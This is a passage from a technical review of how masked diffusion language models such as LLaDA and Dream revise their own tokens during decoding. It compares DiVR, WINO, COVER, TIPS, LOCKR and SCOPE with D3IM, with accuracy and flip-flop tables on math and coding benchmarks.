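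Because fixing single tokens worked poorly, Oh and colleagues built DiVR, which rewrites whole blocks. A verifier, trained on whether the model's own answers were right, scores the partial text after each 32-token block. If the score is low, the sampler masks the whole block, draws four alternatives at random and keeps the best-scoring version. On GSM8K, this raised a fine-tuned LLaDA's accuracy from 68.7% to 78.8% with 2.1 times the computation. The same procedure reached only 72.2% when it used the average stored confidence as the score.

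DiVR corrected 154 GSM8K answers, and in 114 of them the first block it replaced was the first block of the solution. A new first block depends only on the prompt, but a new later block also depends on the blocks before it and inherits any mistake they made in the set-up. DiVR can't replace those earlier blocks once it has moved past them.

### How often remasked tokens return

In ordinary text, most remasked positions get the same token again, which is called a flip-flop. Frković and colleagues measured how often this happened with WINO at a range of filling thresholds. On average, about 75% to 90% of remasked positions flip-flopped on LLaDA, and about 80% to 95% on Dream. On LLaDA, the rates were similar in right and wrong answers.

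| Flip-flop rate | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 74.6% | 76.3% | 85.6% | 81.9% |
| Wrong answers | 77.9% | 77.6% | 82.4% | 81.9% |

These rates count every remasked token that comes back unchanged, including correct tokens that were remasked unnecessarily and properly restored, so they don't measure how often repair fails. Suppose a sampler remasks 100 tokens, 80 correct and 20 wrong. It restores all the correct ones and fixes 15 of the wrong ones, while the other 5 come back unchanged. The flip-flop rate is 85%, even though the sampler fixed three-quarters of the errors it found. The rate would also be 85% if all 100 tokens had been wrong and the sampler had fixed 15.

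False alarms probably make up much of the total. Almost all the tokens in a wrong solution to a school math problem can be correct, which would explain why the rates barely differ between right and wrong answers. WINO's rule can also cause false alarms, because it can remask a token that is still the top candidate. The sampler will then restore that token unless the context changes.

Xiang and colleagues counted the revisions made by three methods on HumanEval and MATH-500. Multiplying revisions per answer by the share that changed a token gives the actual changes per answer.

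| Method | LLaDA: revisions per answer | Share that changed the token | Changes per answer | Dream: revisions per answer | Share that changed the token | Changes per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saber | 64.5 | 0.6% | 0.4 | 81.3 | 1.0% | 0.8 |
| WINO | 17.7 | 11.0% | 1.9 | 26.1 | 3.3% | 0.8 |
| COVER | 1.3 | 77.7% | 1.0 | 0.2 | 76.3% | 0.2 |

COVER's high share comes largely from its rule of keeping any token that is still the top candidate, because a check that keeps the token doesn't count as a revision. COVER avoids wasted remasking, but WINO changed more tokens per answer on both models. The counts don't show how many of the changes were improvements.

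### Adapted text or a preferred token

The two main explanations for a returning error are that the surrounding text has adapted to the wrong token, or that the model favours that token regardless of what it wrote later. Frković and colleagues tested the first explanation by remasking neighbours along with each flagged token. One version remasked the one or two positions on either side, and another remasked tokens filled in the same step or the next. Neither improved accuracy, and the flip-flop rate stayed the same or rose.

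They also sampled tokens randomly at remasked positions, at a temperature of 1, instead of taking the top candidate. This lowered the flip-flop rate slightly but had no significant effect on accuracy. They concluded that the problem lies in the model's probabilities, which strongly favour the original token.

The tests make nearby text an unlikely cause, but they leave more distant text in place. If a solution states a wrong total and uses it three sentences later, remasking the words next to the first mention leaves the second one visible. False alarms also complicate the result, because correct tokens flagged by mistake should return whatever happens to their neighbours. The Sudoku study, which doesn't have that problem, suggests that both explanations are partly right, since wrong digits were very likely from the outset and removing more text fixed some puzzles.

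The case for adapted text is stronger when a whole partial answer is involved. In *TIPS*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a small controller to decide at each step which of LLaDA's tokens should be visible and which masked. The controller learns from whether final answers are right, while LLaDA stays unchanged. The researchers tested the controller on 1,819 GSM8K and MATH-500 problems.

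In one experiment, a confidence-threshold sampler ran for 32 passes, then TIPS took over for another 32, and accuracy was 31.3%. TIPS reached 57.6% in 32 passes when it started from an empty sequence, so discarding the inherited text would have given better results. Part of the gap may arise because the controller was trained only on partial texts it had produced itself, not on another sampler's. Finished answers were even harder to change. Four extra passes with TIPS corrected 5 of 600 wrong answers and made none of the 1,219 right answers wrong.

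Hiding a token may help even if the model then predicts the same token again, because other positions can change while it is hidden. Switching off remasking in the trained controller lowered accuracy by 7 to 13 points, depending on the number of passes. A controller retrained without remasking still scored 0.8 to 8.4 points below the original. The researchers suggest that part of the benefit comes from temporarily removing misleading tokens. But hiding a correct token can deprive other positions of useful context, so COVER keeps the tokens it checks visible to those positions.

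Masking a wrong token removes it from the input, which *Targeted Remasking* (2026) describes as the main advantage of masking over replacement. But text already written to fit the token remains and can lead the model to predict the same token again.

Token positions can also prevent an error from being corrected. Engels and colleagues found that DiffusionGemma often kept an early wrong answer when correcting it would have meant shifting the rest of the text. A masked diffusion model has a similar problem when the right word needs two tokens but the sampler has remasked only one position.

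An answer that stays the same for many steps is therefore not necessarily correct. *LOCKR* (2026) defines an early lock-in as an answer that, at the midpoint of generation, has not changed over the most recent half of the steps so far. With 101 recorded steps, numbered from 0, the answer must be the same from step 25 to step 50. An early lock-in can be right or wrong, and the paper uses the model's internal states to look for the wrong ones.

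### Training on the model's own committed tokens

A network can also repeat a wrong token because the token is still in its input. *Revise, Don't Freeze* calls this preservation bias. At positions where LLaDA had confidently filled in a wrong token, the researchers left the token visible and recorded the network's new top prediction. They repeated the test after a short training procedure called SCOPE.

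| New prediction | Original LLaDA | After SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong token | 70.1% | 17.0% |
| The correct token | 9.2% | 50.2% |
| Another wrong token | 20.7% | 32.8% |

The 70.1% doesn't measure copying alone. The model had chosen these tokens with high confidence, so it might have predicted many of them again even with the position masked.

The bias matters most for D3IM, the paper's sampler, which never keeps a token just because it is already visible. At step t of T, D3IM predicts all L positions again, keeps the L × t / T predictions with the highest confidence and masks the rest. With 256 positions and 64 steps, it keeps 4 tokens after the first step and 8 after the second. A visible token can stay the same, turn back into a mask or change directly into another token.

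With the original LLaDA, D3IM did worse than the usual sampler. On one GSM8K problem it made 274 changes, many of which switched the same positions back and forth between words and line breaks. Preventing D3IM from replacing one token directly with another raised accuracy from 47.0% to 63.0% on 200 GSM8K problems.

SCOPE trains the network on partial texts that contain its own guesses:

1. Mask some of the tokens in a real text.
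2. Let the model guess the masked tokens, sampling at a temperature of 1.5 so that it makes more mistakes.
3. Put the most confident 30% of the guesses into the text and leave the other positions masked.
4. Train the model to predict the original token at all these positions, both guessed and masked.

Some guesses are right and some are wrong, so the network can't do well by always copying visible tokens or by always rejecting them. PRISM also trains on a model's own guesses, but it learns a separate quality score. SCOPE changes the predictions themselves. Half the training steps use the ordinary masked objective. The procedure takes 500 steps, or about 20 minutes on one A100 processor.

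At 64 steps, accuracy rose substantially only when the researchers combined the training with the new sampler.

| Model and sampler | GSM8K | MATH-500 | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA, usual sampler | 55.3% | 18.8% | 14.0% |
| Original LLaDA, D3IM | 48.0% | 17.8% | 5.5% |
| After SCOPE, usual sampler | 52.8% | 19.2% | 6.7% |
| After SCOPE, D3IM | 68.3% | 23.6% | 29.3% |

Further training alone doesn't explain the gain. The same amount of ordinary masked training, followed by D3IM, gave 46.2% on GSM8K. SCOPE also didn't help samplers that revise tokens by masking them first. One such sampler, ReMDM-conf, fell from 54.8% to 52.5% on GSM8K, probably because it never uses the network's new ability to replace a visible token directly.

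The 64-step baseline is weak, because LLaDA filled four tokens per step, or eight on MATH-500, in one long block. With 256 steps, SCOPE and D3IM reached 73.8% on GSM8K and 34.8% on HumanEval. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, the same LLaDA model reached 74.9% and 39.6% by filling one token per step in blocks of 64 without remasking. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough. On MBPP, SCOPE and D3IM scored 36.6% with 256 steps, below the original model's 39.2% with the usual sampler. All the SCOPE results come from single runs on one model.

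SCOPE's training also leaves out the situation in the two-cell example. The model makes its guesses in a single pass, and the other visible tokens come from the real text, so none of the tokens around a wrong guess were chosen to fit it. During generation, the model may have chosen many later tokens to fit the error. *Revise, Don't Freeze* reports that D3IM's corrections after SCOPE tend to be local, such as changing "hour" to "minute" or replacing a wrong digit, and that D3IM can't reorganise a solution that needs a different approach.
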